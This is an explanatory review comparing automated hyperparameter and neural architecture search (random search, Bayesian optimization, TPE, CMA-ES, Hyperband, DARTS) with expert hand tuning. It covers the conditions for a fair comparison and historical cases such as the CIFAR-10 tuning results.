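# Automated architecture and hyperparameter search versus expert tuning: what the evidence shows

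## What is tuned, who tunes it, and what a fair comparison needs

Before training a neural network, someone has to decide how many layers it will have, how those layers connect, how large a step training takes at each update, and many other settings. Researchers have mostly made these choices by experience and trial and error. Programs that make them instead date back to at least the late 1980s (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Architecture Search*), and now range from simple random draws to language models that rewrite training code. Researchers have long studied whether such programs choose better than experienced people, and whether the improvement justifies the computing it takes, but the evidence is rather uneven.

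Once people have decided which settings may vary and over what ranges, an automated search usually matches an experienced tuner and sometimes does better. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) found that settings drawn at random did as well as a careful mixture of hand tuning and systematic search on four of seven data sets, and better on one. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) started several search methods from settings that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had chosen for a small language model, and the best conventional algorithms improved on those settings within a day's computing. Broader claims for automation have held up less well. Several reported advantages shrank once researchers tuned the weaker method equally, and some networks credited to automated design owed more to how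 people trained them than to their layout. Automated search also needs many training runs, and the largest models seldom allow more than one at full length.

### Parameters, hyperparameters and trials

Suppose someone wants a network that recognises handwritten digits in small grey-scale images. The network contains thousands of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The training program feeds in some labelled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right digit. It then works out the gradient *g*, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A simple version of the update is

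*w* ← *w* − *ηg* − *ηδw*

where *η* is the learning rate, which scales the step, and *δ* is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so discourages the network from fitting accidents of the training images. The rule that turns gradients into updates is the optimizer. Nothing in the update alters *η* or *δ* themselves. They are hyperparameters, settings that someone fixes before training and that training does not learn.

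The number of layers, or depth, is also a hyperparameter. It is part of the architecture, which also includes the kinds of layers, their sizes and their connections. Architectural choices depend on each other in a way that numeric settings mostly do not. For example, the size of a seventh layer matters only if the network has at least seven layers. White and colleagues describe an architecture as a graph of discrete choices and note that methods built for such graphs often work much better on them than general-purpose tuning methods do.

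Weight decay, unlike the weights themselves, has to be chosen using data that the network did not train on. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. If a program minimised the training loss over weights and hyperparameters together, it would always choose the weakest weight decay available, whatever the data, because any weight decay makes the training examples harder to fit.

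Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. In one of their digit experiments, Bergstra and Bengio used 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. Researchers fit the weights on the training set. After each training run, they compute the average loss on the validation set (the validation loss), and they choose the configuration with the lowest. They use the test set only after that choice is final, because the best of many configurations probably owes part of its validation score to luck with those particular 2,000 images.

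In symbols, Franceschi and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

*f*(*λ*) = *M*(*A*(*D*, *λ*), *V*)

where *λ* is a complete configuration of hyperparameters, *A* is the training procedure applied to the training data *D*, and *M* measures the error of the resulting network on the validation data *V*. There is generally no usable formula for *f*. To learn its value at one point, someone has to train a network there, and one configuration trained (fully or partly) and scored is a trial. Trials are slow. Training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, takes more than two hours on the rented cloud machine that they give as an example.

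Trials are also noisy. Each trial starts from random weights and sees its images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two trials of the same configuration with different seeds end with different scores.

### How experts tune by hand

An expert who tunes by hand usually starts from the software's defaults, values from a published paper on a similar model, or whatever worked on the last project. The expert then changes one thing, trains again and looks at the result.

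Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, turns this habit into a procedure. The tuner begins with a simple configuration, picks one narrow question per round, and adopts a change only on strong evidence. If the question is whether more layers help the digit classifier, the guide calls depth the scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate a nuisance hyperparameter. The best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, so the tuner has to find a good one for each depth before comparing depths. The tuner keeps other settings fixed, and the conclusion holds only for those values.

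Much of the skill lies in reading the loss curve, the plot of loss against training steps. If validation loss falls and then rises, that suggests overfitting, and the tuner responds with more weight decay or another form of regularization. If the curve is still falling at the end, a longer run may help. Large swings late in training can mean the learning rate is too high at that stage, while a rising training loss usually indicates a bug.

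Some experts also intervene during a run. *MLtuner* (2018) describes practitioners who watch an image classifier train and lower the learning rate by hand whenever accuracy stops rising. Others multiply the rate by a constant factor at regular intervals. They don't have to watch the run, but the factor is another hyperparameter, and finding a good value often takes several complete training runs.

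The knowledge experts carry from one project to the next is harder to specify. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners. Those who felt they understood their models well claimed to find suitable values without an extensive search, and some tuned by hand to learn how the model behaves. Such knowledge is real but partly tacit. Nobody can replay it, because a record of manual tuning preserves the values tried but not the reasons for trying them. This also makes the efficiency of hand tuning difficult to measure, and Hasebrook and colleagues knew of no hard evidence that it outperforms the more advanced automated methods. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2013), in *Making a Science of Model Search*, observed that people often have to retune an algorithm when they apply it to a new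 kind of problem.

Grid search is the usual supplement to hand tuning. The tuner lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and a program trains every combination. Learning rates normally go up by multiples, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Five learning rates, four weight decays and three depths make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 trials. Adding two more hyperparameters with five values each raises the count to 1,500, which would take one machine 125 days at two hours per trial. The count grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, so grids stay small and people have to choose their values well. Bergstra and Bengio described the most widely used strategy of the time as a combination of manual and grid search, in which a researcher finds a promising region by hand and then runs a grid over it. They added that, given a cluster of machines, a grid typically finds better settings than purely manual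 tuning does in the same time.

### The three parts of an automated search

Any automated search needs a search space (the set of configurations it may try), a rule for choosing the next trial, and a way to score each trial. "Search algorithm" usually means the rule, but the space and the scoring matter at least as much, and people normally design both.

Search spaces for architectures draw heavily on networks that people had already invented. ResNet and Inception, two successful human designs, inspired NAS-Bench-101, a collection of 423,624 image-classification architectures. According to White and colleagues, a small space full of hand-picked decisions lets a program find a strong network quickly, while a large space of primitive parts takes much longer to search but allows for new designs. Google calls searching the entire space of configurations impractical because no existing algorithm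 can do it efficiently without human guidance.

The choice of what to include in the search space can determine the result. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which Yogatama and colleagues tuned logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate positive from negative product reviews. They chose to let the search program also decide how to turn text into numbers, a step that other researchers had fixed in advance. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, the leading approach at the time.

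Ferreira and colleagues went further than most to keep human judgement out of the search space. They wrote a program to extract 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training script instead of picking them by hand. They still set the ranges by hand, allowing between 4 and 24 layers, for instance, where Karpathy's default was 8. People also chose the scoring method. Each trial lasted five minutes, so a configuration that does better only with longer training would have lost.

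Expert tuning often includes automated search. Google advises experts to run a search algorithm in every round of tuning and to revise the search space as they learn, so a good deal of what is called expert tuning is partly automated. Language-model agents also blur the distinction, because they propose changes, run experiments and read the results in a loop, as an expert does. An agent that edits training code isn't limited to a fixed list of settings, though *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) raises the question of whether such agents really search over architectures or merely adjust numbers inside one. Comparisons therefore seldom separate machine from human cleanly. Most of those available test the rule for choosing trials, using a search space and scoring method that people supplied.

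### What a fair comparison holds equal

Such a contest can still be informative if the two sides differ only in the thing under test. Six conditions matter most.

1. The same search space. A side that searches a narrow space of configurations already known to be good takes credit for the people who narrowed it.
2. The same number and cost of trials. More trials, or longer ones, give one side more chances at a high score whatever its skill.
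3. The same training recipe, which means everything about training except the architecture: optimizer, learning-rate schedule, data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples), regularization (restraints such as weight decay) and length. A better recipe on one side passes for a better architecture.
4. Starting defaults of equal quality. Stale or careless defaults on one side make the other look like progress.
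5. Test data that neither side uses for selection. A side that picks its winner by test score reports its luck as accuracy.
6. Repeats over several seeds. When each side runs once, the luckier one can win.

Violating the third condition has been especially damaging in architecture search. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite an analysis of one popular search space on CIFAR-10. Stronger augmentation and regularization, more channels per layer and longer training together added 3 percentage points of test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1. Two papers that used different training recipes can therefore report a gap that has nothing to do with their search methods. Lindauer and Hutter recommend drawing one architecture at random from the space and training it with the same recipe. If it does nearly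 as well as the architecture the search chose, the result comes mostly from the space and the recipe.

A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning each method, even if the best settings differ. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with ten others. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, so using the same value for both would put at least one at a disadvantage. Several earlier papers had compared new optimizers with a recipe published with the language model GPT-3. By changing only that recipe's learning rate, Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings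 to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from warmup length to numerical precision.

None of this requires bad faith. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) speculates that inventors tune their own method more successfully because they know it better. The same would apply to a researcher who builds a search algorithm and also supplies the "expert" baseline.

The time a search takes is easy to undercount. If a method runs *k* searches in parallel, each taking time *T*(search), and then spends *T*(valid) checking each result before picking one, Lindauer and Hutter count the total as *k* × (*T*(search) + *T*(valid)). Four ten-hour searches with five-hour checks therefore count as 60 hours, not ten. They would also include any time spent tuning the search method itself, since otherwise manual work has only moved from the network to the search method. Expert tuning is undercounted too, because an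 expert's sense of a good learning rate comes from trials on earlier projects, which no comparison includes. When language models do the tuning, the time they take to generate suggestions can also go uncounted. Ferreira and colleagues left it out, though they gave every method the same 24 hours of training time.

Even when researchers don't use the test set to choose a trial, the one they report can depend partly on luck, because several trials often have almost the same validation score. Bergstra and Bengio dealt with this by averaging the test scores of all trials, weighting each by the probability that it was truly the best.

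A fair comparison needs to repeat the search as well as the training. Google distinguishes variation between training runs of one configuration from variation between whole searches, which may select different configurations if their seeds differ. Variation between searches can be large. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, the evolutionary search algorithm CMA-ES reached 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst, on a measure of language-model loss where lower is better. That gap is larger than the one between the averages of the first- and fifth-placed methods in the main comparison of nine, which were 0.9763 and 0.9814. Each method had three seeds, enough to reveal a spread of that size but too few to estimate it precisely.

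## How search methods choose what to try, and what theory predicts

Random search, the simplest automated method, draws configurations independently from the search space, trains each one, and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. More elaborate methods use earlier scores to choose later trials, or stop weak trials early. These methods save computation only when their assumptions about the problem hold, so it matters where those assumptions come from.

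### Random search and the settings that matter

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the configurations in a space are good enough. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *T* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that at least one draw hits is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If "good enough" means the best 5% of the space, random search needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding a good enough configuration. If it means the best 1%, random search needs 299. These numbers don't depend on how many hyperparameters there are.

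"Best 5%" is only a rank within the search space. If the ranges exclude every workable learning rate, even the best 5% of configurations are bad. If only one configuration in 10,000 is outstanding, 59 draws have about a 0.6% chance of finding one. The share of good configurations varies a lot between problems. When Bergstra and Bengio tuned small networks on plain handwritten digits, searches of four or eight trials often did as well as much larger ones, so good configurations probably filled between an eighth and a quarter of the space. On rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, results still varied considerably after 16 or 32 trials.

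Adding hyperparameters usually reduces *p*, the chance that a randomly drawn configuration is good. In an example from Franceschi and colleagues, a configuration is good only if each of three settings falls in the right half of its range. Then *p* is 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of success. With six such settings, *p* is 1/64, and the same chance of success takes 191 draws. But a setting that hardly affects the loss can take any value, so adding one doesn't reduce *p*. When a few settings account for most of the variation in the loss, the problem has low effective dimensionality.

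Random search beats a grid when only some of the settings matter. Bergstra and Bengio illustrate this with nine trials over two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid covers only three values of the important setting, each three times, while nine random draws cover nine different values. Someone who knew which setting mattered could lay out a better grid, but that is often hard to know in advance. In their experiments with seven hyperparameters, between one and four mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate always mattered, while the strength of the weight penalty was important on some data sets and the number of hidden units on others. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

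Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found a similar pattern in newer networks. They trained 1,024 random configurations of each of several models and studied how the best scores were distributed. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. Configurations within *δ* of the lowest possible loss therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √*δ* in each of the *d* directions that matter, so its volume is proportional to *δ*^(*d*/2). If noise is small, halving the gap to the lowest possible loss takes about 2^(*d*/2) times as many random trials, which is twice as many for *d* = 2 and about 11 times as many for *d* = 7.

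The estimates of *d* were low. Three image networks, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to the much newer ConvNext, had about two effective hyperparameters out of seven, and two versions of the language model DeBERTa had about one out of five. An effective hyperparameter can be a combination of settings, so a tuner can't use these estimates to decide which five to ignore. The low estimates do help explain why such a crude method is hard to beat by much.

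Random draws can also cluster by chance. With two settings and four draws, the probability that each quarter of the space gets one draw is only 3/32. Quasi-random sequences, such as the Sobol sequence, spread trials more evenly without lining them up as a grid does. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, the Sobol sequence beat random search by a few percentage points.

### Bayesian optimization

Random search is just as likely to try a high learning rate after ten such trials have failed as it was before. Bayesian optimization avoids this by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) presents one influential version for tuning, which runs in a loop.

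1. The program trains a few configurations, usually random ones.
2. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap stand-in for the true validation loss. For any untried configuration *λ*, the surrogate gives a predicted loss *μ*(*λ*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*λ*) that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It uses both numbers to compute an acquisition function, which measures how worthwhile each candidate would be as the next trial.
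4. It trains the candidate with the highest value, adds the new score to the record and returns to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the losses of any set of configurations as jointly normally distributed. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the losses of two configurations based on how far apart they are. Predictions are more uncertain for configurations farther from any completed trial.

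The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If *f*(best) is that loss, then

EI(*λ*) = *σ*(*λ*) × [*γ*Φ(*γ*) + *φ*(*γ*)], where *γ* = (*f*(best) − *μ*(*λ*)) / *σ*(*λ*)

Here Φ(*γ*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *γ*, and *φ*(*γ*) is the height of the bell curve at *γ*.

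Suppose the best loss so far is 0.30. Candidate A is close to the best trial, with a predicted loss of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its *γ* is 1, and its expected improvement is 0.01 × (0.841 + 0.242) = 0.011. Candidate B is in an untried region, with a predicted loss of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Its *γ* is −0.33, and its expected improvement is 0.06 × (−0.123 + 0.377) = 0.015. The program trains B because its expected improvement is higher. B has only a 37% chance of beating the best loss, against 84% for A, but it could lower the loss by much more.

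Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process works well when each trial takes a lot of computation and there are few settings to tune. On a standard test function and on a simple digit classifier with four hyperparameters, the method of Snoek and colleagues needed fewer than half as many trials as TPE, which models the trials differently. But the computing time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, which becomes prohibitive after a few thousand. Kernels are also hard to design for spaces with many settings, or with settings that exist only in some architectures. The search is also sequential, because each choice depends on earlier scores. To use several machines at once, Snoek and colleagues average the acquisition function over possible results of the trials still running.

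### TPE and CMA-ES

A Gaussian process predicts the loss from the configuration. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, instead models which configurations tend to go with good losses. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. After some random trials, the program puts the best fraction, for instance 15% (three of 20 trials), in a "better" group and the rest in a "worse" group. It then smooths each group into a probability density by placing a small bell curve on every trial, with *l*(*λ*) for the better group and *g*(*λ*) for the worse one. Finally, it draws a number of candidates from *l* and trains the one with the highest ratio *l*(*λ*)/*g*(*λ*).

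If a learning rate of 0.003 has density 0.6 in the better group and 0.1 in the worse group, its ratio is 6. A rate of 0.01 with densities of 0.8 and 0.4 has a ratio of 2. More of the good trials were near 0.01, but more of the bad ones were too, so TPE ranks 0.003 higher.

Ranking candidates by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by their probability of beating the threshold between the groups. In the earlier example, this ranking would favour the safe candidate A, so Watanabe describes TPE as tending to search locally. TPE's settings also affect its search. On one test function, TPE took around 500 trials to find the best region when it kept a fixed fraction of trials in the better group, but around 100 when it shrank that fraction as trials accumulated.

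TPE handles conditional settings easily because it estimates the density for the size of a third layer, for example, using only trials that had a third layer. Bergstra and colleagues applied it to a space of over 200 hyperparameters for image recognition. On a face-matching task, TPE found a better result within 200 trials than random search found in 2,000.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, has no model of the loss at all. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the space, defined by a centre, an overall width and a covariance matrix that describes its shape. In each round the program

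- draws a batch of configurations from the distribution and trains them all;
- ranks them and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half;
- stretches the distribution along directions in which successful steps have gone;
- widens it if the centre keeps moving the same way, and narrows it if successive moves cancel out.

If the best configurations in several rounds combine a higher learning rate with a lower weight decay, the CMA-ES sampling distribution becomes a tilted ellipse, and later draws tend to change both settings together. A basic version of TPE can't represent this link because it fits each setting separately. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of scores, so a disastrous loss has the same influence as any other last-place score. However, it needs many trials to learn the distribution's shape. With 14 hyperparameters, the covariance matrix contains 105 separate numbers,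 and the customary batch is only 11 trials. CMA-ES also assumes numeric settings that vary smoothly, so it handles a choice between optimizers poorly.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving saves effort within each trial by training many configurations briefly and continuing only with the leaders, whereas the methods so far choose which configurations to train. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that keeps the best third of the configurations after each round. It might start with 27 random configurations and train each for 3 epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. The best 9 then continue to a total of 9 epochs, the best 3 of those to 27, and the best one to 81.

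Each round uses 81 epochs, so the total is 324, even if every round restarts training from scratch. Training all 27 configurations in full would take 2,187 epochs. In 324 epochs, only four configurations could be trained in full. By the random-search formula, four random draws have a 19% chance of including one of the best 5% of configurations, while 27 draws have a 75% chance.

The saving depends on early rankings persisting. The program may drop a configuration with a low learning rate because it looks poor after 3 epochs, even though it would have won after 81. According to Li and colleagues, comparing two configurations is safe once each loss is certain to be within half the gap between their final losses of its own final value. If the final losses would be 0.30 and 0.34, each must be within 0.02. Slow convergence or a small gap delays that point. Two excellent configurations are therefore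 hard to separate early, but confusing them does little harm.

Researchers usually don't know in advance how soon the rankings will settle, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each with a different starting point. These runs are called brackets, and Li and colleagues use five brackets for a maximum of 81 epochs.

| Bracket | Configurations and epochs in each round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 for 1 epoch, 27 for 3, 9 for 9, 3 for 27, 1 for 81 |
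| 2 | 27 for 3 epochs, 9 for 9, 3 for 27, 1 for 81 |
| 3 | 9 for 9 epochs, 3 for 27, 1 for 81 |
| 4 | 6 for 27 epochs, 2 for 81 |
| 5 | 5 for 81 epochs |

Bracket 5 is ordinary random search, which protects against problems where early scores are useless. Running all the brackets takes roughly five times as much computation as running one. When Li and colleagues tuned a small digit classifier, bracket 2 did best on average over 70 repeats, and Hyperband as a whole came close to it.

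In tests on larger image networks, Hyperband was more than ten times faster than three Bayesian methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On pictures of house numbers, though, a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule did better. Later methods combine the two approaches, using a surrogate model to choose configurations and Hyperband to set how long each one trains. Besides shorter runs, a search can use training on part of the data as a proxy, or a smaller model, as long as the smaller model's best settings carry over to the large one.

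### Searching over architectures

Bayesian optimization and random search also work on architectures, but three other approaches grew up specifically around them. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, researchers at Google, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Their controller is itself a neural network. It describes an architecture one choice at a time (the filter size in layer one, the number of filters, and so on) by giving a probability to each option and drawing one. The program trains the resulting network and uses its validation accuracy as the reward *R*. It then updates the controller's weights *θ*:

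*θ* ← *θ* + *η*(*R* − *b*)∇log *P*(*a*)

*P*(*a*) is the probability that the controller gave to architecture *a*, ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*, *η* is the learning rate and *b* is the average of recent rewards. If the average is 92% and a new architecture reaches 94%, the update makes all of its choices more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If it reaches 90%, the update makes them all less likely. Useless choices appear in both good and bad architectures, so the updates to their probabilities cancel out, but only over many trials.

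Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained architectures and uses no controller. The program picks a few architectures at random and copies the best of them with one small change, or mutation, such as replacing one operation or rerouting one connection. It then trains the copy and adds it to the population. In a well-known version by Esteban Real and colleagues, the program then removes the oldest member, whatever its score. An architecture that did well because of a lucky random seed therefore disappears unless its descendants also do well when trained afresh. The method assumes that small changes to a good architecture usually produce another good one.

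Both approaches train each candidate separately, often for thousands of candidates. Weight sharing avoids most of this training. For example, a network with 20 positions and three possible operations at each has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible architectures, but only 60 operations. The program builds one large network, a supernet, that contains all 60. At each training step, it picks one path through the supernet and updates only the weights on that path. Afterwards, it can score any candidate without further training by switching on that candidate's operations and measuring validation accuracy.

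DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced in 2018, removes even the separate trials. Instead of choosing one operation at a position, it computes a weighted average of them all:

output(*x*) = Σ *s*(*k*) × *o*(*k*, *x*), where *s*(*k*) = exp(*α*(*k*)) / Σ exp(*α*(*j*))

Here *o*(*k*, *x*) is the result of applying operation *k* to the input *x*, and *α*(*k*) is an adjustable number that sets the operation's share. With three operations and *α* values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. The output changes smoothly with *α*, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture much as it adjusts weights. DARTS alternates between updating the weights on training data and updating the *α* values on validation data, for the same reason that weight decay has to be tuned on separate data. At the end it keeps only the operations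 with the largest shares.

Sharing weights enormously reduces computation, but it assumes that a candidate's score with shared weights reflects how well it would do after training alone. This is a strong assumption because an operation's weights have to serve billions of architectures at once. In later controlled tests, the rankings from shared weights and from separate training often disagreed. DARTS has a further difficulty because an operation that made up 58% of a mixture during the search has to work alone in the final architecture.

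### Why no rule is best in general

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for optimization, which states that all search rules that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over all possible assignments of scores to a finite set of configurations. For example, suppose there are three configurations, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems, and a rule can try two configurations. The first trial succeeds in four of the eight problems. In the other four, each remaining configuration is good in two, so the second trial succeeds in two, whichever configuration the rule picks. Every rule therefore finds a good configuration in six of the eight problems. The first result doesn't help the rule choose the second trial because, across all possible problems, one configuration's score is unrelated to another's.

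Real tuning problems differ sharply from this average. Most of the assignments it covers are pure noise, in which the result at a learning rate of 0.0011 is no help in predicting the result at 0.0010. The loss surfaces that Lourie and colleagues measured, by contrast, are smooth near the optimum and depend on few directions. The theorem therefore allows other methods to beat random search in practice, but it implies that any advantage has to come from assumptions that suit the problem.

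The main assumption in Bayesian optimization is the kernel. Snoek and colleagues rejected one popular kernel because it implied unrealistically smooth loss functions, and chose one that implied rougher functions. Li and colleagues note that random search eventually finds the best configuration whatever the shape of the function, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of settings. The time Bayesian optimization takes also grows exponentially unless the problem has some additional structure.

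The theorem also applies to an expert who tunes by hand. The expert does well by knowing how networks tend to behave, and an algorithm does well if its designers or users have supplied similar knowledge. Theory alone can't settle which will win, but it suggests that the outcome largely depends on which side has the better prior knowledge and how efficiently each combines it with new results.

### How expert knowledge enters, and what a wrong guess costs

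The crudest way for an expert to supply knowledge is to narrow the search ranges. Suppose that good configurations fill 1% of a space and that an expert halves the ranges of three settings without excluding any good configurations. Good configurations now fill 8% of the remaining space, and a random search needs 36 draws instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the expert cuts off the good region by mistake, *p* falls to zero, and no search method can find a good configuration within those ranges.

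The scale used to sample a range matters as well as its endpoints. If a program draws learning rates uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.1, 90% of the draws are above 0.01. If it draws them on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten gets an equal share, only 25% are. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that search spaces refined over years of work on the same few benchmarks may also explain why random search does well on architectures.

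Defaults guide a search more gently. A program can train the expert's usual configuration first, or centre CMA-ES's initial distribution on it. A poor default wastes little more than one trial in Bayesian optimization, but it can waste several rounds in CMA-ES if the initial distribution is narrow. Human judgement also shapes the search algorithms. Bergstra and colleagues chose TPE's settings by watching its progress on one of their face data sets, and conceded that this was "something of a departure from the spirit of this research".

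The most flexible option is an explicit prior, a probability distribution that says where the expert thinks the best configuration lies. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) represents each guess as a bell curve centred on one configuration. A method called πBO, which Carl Hvarfner and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies the acquisition function by such a prior and weakens it as results come in:

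EI(*λ*) × *π*(*λ*)^(*c*/*n*)

Here *π*(*λ*) is the expert's probability density, *n* is the number of trials so far, and *c* is a constant that reflects the expert's confidence. If the expert considers one region ten times as likely as another and *c* is 10, the favoured region still has a tenfold advantage after ten trials. After 100 trials the advantage falls to a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and the choice depends mostly on the measured scores.

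Good priors can save a lot of computation. Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, added priors to successive halving. Their program predicts each configuration's final score from its partial training curve and stops the whole search once the prior and the results together identify a near-best configuration. With a highly informative prior based on the ranking of the configurations, it used about 80% less training on an artificial benchmark and about 35% less on LCBench, a collection of real training curves, with almost no loss of quality. An expert rarely has anything as good as a ranking of 256 configurations, so savings in practice are probably smaller. When the researchers reversed the ranking, the search took roughly its normal length. A bad prior can delay the early stop, but the program never exceeds the budget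 of ordinary successive halving.

Other recent methods also recover from bad advice, but recovery takes time. *HapBO* (2026) takes expert advice in ordinary language. On four artificial functions, its advantage over methods without priors shrank as the advice got worse. In separate tuning tests, its developers placed the prior at the worst known configuration. HapBO performed worse at first, then moved back towards the results of random search, the best of the methods without priors. *DisCoMBO* (2026) adds a check that tries to detect misleading advice before using it. Even when its developers forced it to accept a severely misleading prior, the method recovered over time.

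There are also mathematical guarantees, but they are weaker than they sound. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) proves that misleading priors don't change the result its method approaches in the long run. The proof assumes that such priors affect only a finite number of trials, which is much of what a user would want it to show. It also sets no useful limit on how long misleading priors can delay the search. Wasting 15 trials matters little in a search of 1,000 short trials, but it would use up most of a search limited to 20 full ones.

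## Human tuners against algorithms on the same task

Researchers have seldom had a person and a program tune the same network under the same rules. In most of the available comparisons, the developers of a search algorithm took a network that an expert had already tuned and tried to beat the published result. This somewhat favours the algorithm, because its developers choose which expert's result to compare against and know the score they have to beat, while the expert has already stopped tuning.

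### Random search against expert-guided search

In 2007 Hugo Larochelle and colleagues tuned deep belief networks, an early type of deep network, on several sets of small images. Each layer first learns patterns from the images without labels, and then the whole network trains on the labels. Both phases have their own learning rates and other settings. Bergstra and Bengio later ran random search on the same kind of network, and their three-layer version had 32 hyperparameters, eight for the whole network and eight for each layer.

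Larochelle's team searched by hand with the help of small grids. They usually started with a fairly small network, tried a few learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, and used the trend in validation error to choose the next values. Once the training settings looked right, they considered making all the layers larger. They spent more time on learning rates than on layer sizes because they had found that learning rates mattered much more. The number of trials depended on how quickly they found a good result. The average was 41, with 102 for digits over photographic backgrounds and 13 for digits over random noise.

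Bergstra and Bengio trained 128 random configurations on each of eight data sets. They found a better network than Larochelle's team on one data set, an equally good one on four, and a worse one on three. All three losses were on digits with cluttered backgrounds. They count only seven data sets in their abstract, with one win and four ties, which implies two losses instead of three.

Each side had some advantages in this comparison. Random search had about three times as many trials, but it chose between one, two and three layers with equal probability, so only about 43 of its 128 configurations would have had three layers. The experts could use up to 6,000 units in the top layer, while random search was limited to 4,000. They also worked through the data sets in turn and applied what they had learned from one to the next, whereas random search started afresh each time. Bergstra and Bengio's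 method of averaging test scores slightly understated their own results.

The experts probably did well because they used earlier results to choose later trials. Bergstra and Bengio remark that manual intervention made the search resemble an adaptive algorithm, which more than made up for the inefficient grids within it. Good configurations were also rare, so even random searches of 64 or more trials varied noticeably in the best network they found. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), which also covers deep belief networks, describes people as very efficient when only a few trials are possible. With enough machines to run more trials, its algorithms found better results than people had.

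### Beating published settings on CIFAR-10

The best-known case of an algorithm beating an expert came a year later, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Alex Krizhevsky had carefully tuned a three-layer convolutional network to a test error of 18%, which matched the best published result for training without altered copies of the images. Snoek and colleagues took his network and code and tuned nine hyperparameters with Bayesian optimization: the learning rate, the number of epochs, four weight penalties, and three settings of a step that rescales the network's internal signals. Their best configuration had a test error of 14.98%.

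On 10,000 test images, that is about 300 fewer mistakes, far more than chance differences between test sets would explain. The winning configuration was also very different from the expert's. Its learning rate was about a hundredth of the expert's, and its weight penalty on the second layer was about a tenth of the penalty on the first. Someone who adjusts one setting at a time from a working configuration could easily miss such a combination, because a much smaller learning rate may help only after other settings have changed.

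The number of epochs was one of the nine hyperparameters, so the two configurations may have trained for different lengths of time. Some of the gain could have come from longer training.

Li and colleagues, who developed Hyperband, found a more serious problem when they tuned the same architecture. They could not reproduce the 14.98% result, even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. They also explained why earlier automated searches had reported lower errors than their own main experiments, which used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. The earlier teams had added the validation images back for the final training run, which gave them 25% more training data, and had also trained for more epochs.

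When Li and colleagues retrained their best configuration on all 50,000 images for 300 epochs, its test error was 17.0%. They cite another automated search, by Domhan and colleagues in 2015, that reached 17.2%. These two results suggest an advantage over the expert of about one percentage point rather than three. The point about extra data concerns differences between automated searches and doesn't show that Krizhevsky used less data than Snoek's team. The failed reproduction doesn't show what went wrong either, but it makes the original margin hard to rely on. Franceschi and colleagues still listed the larger figure among the field's success stories in 2024.

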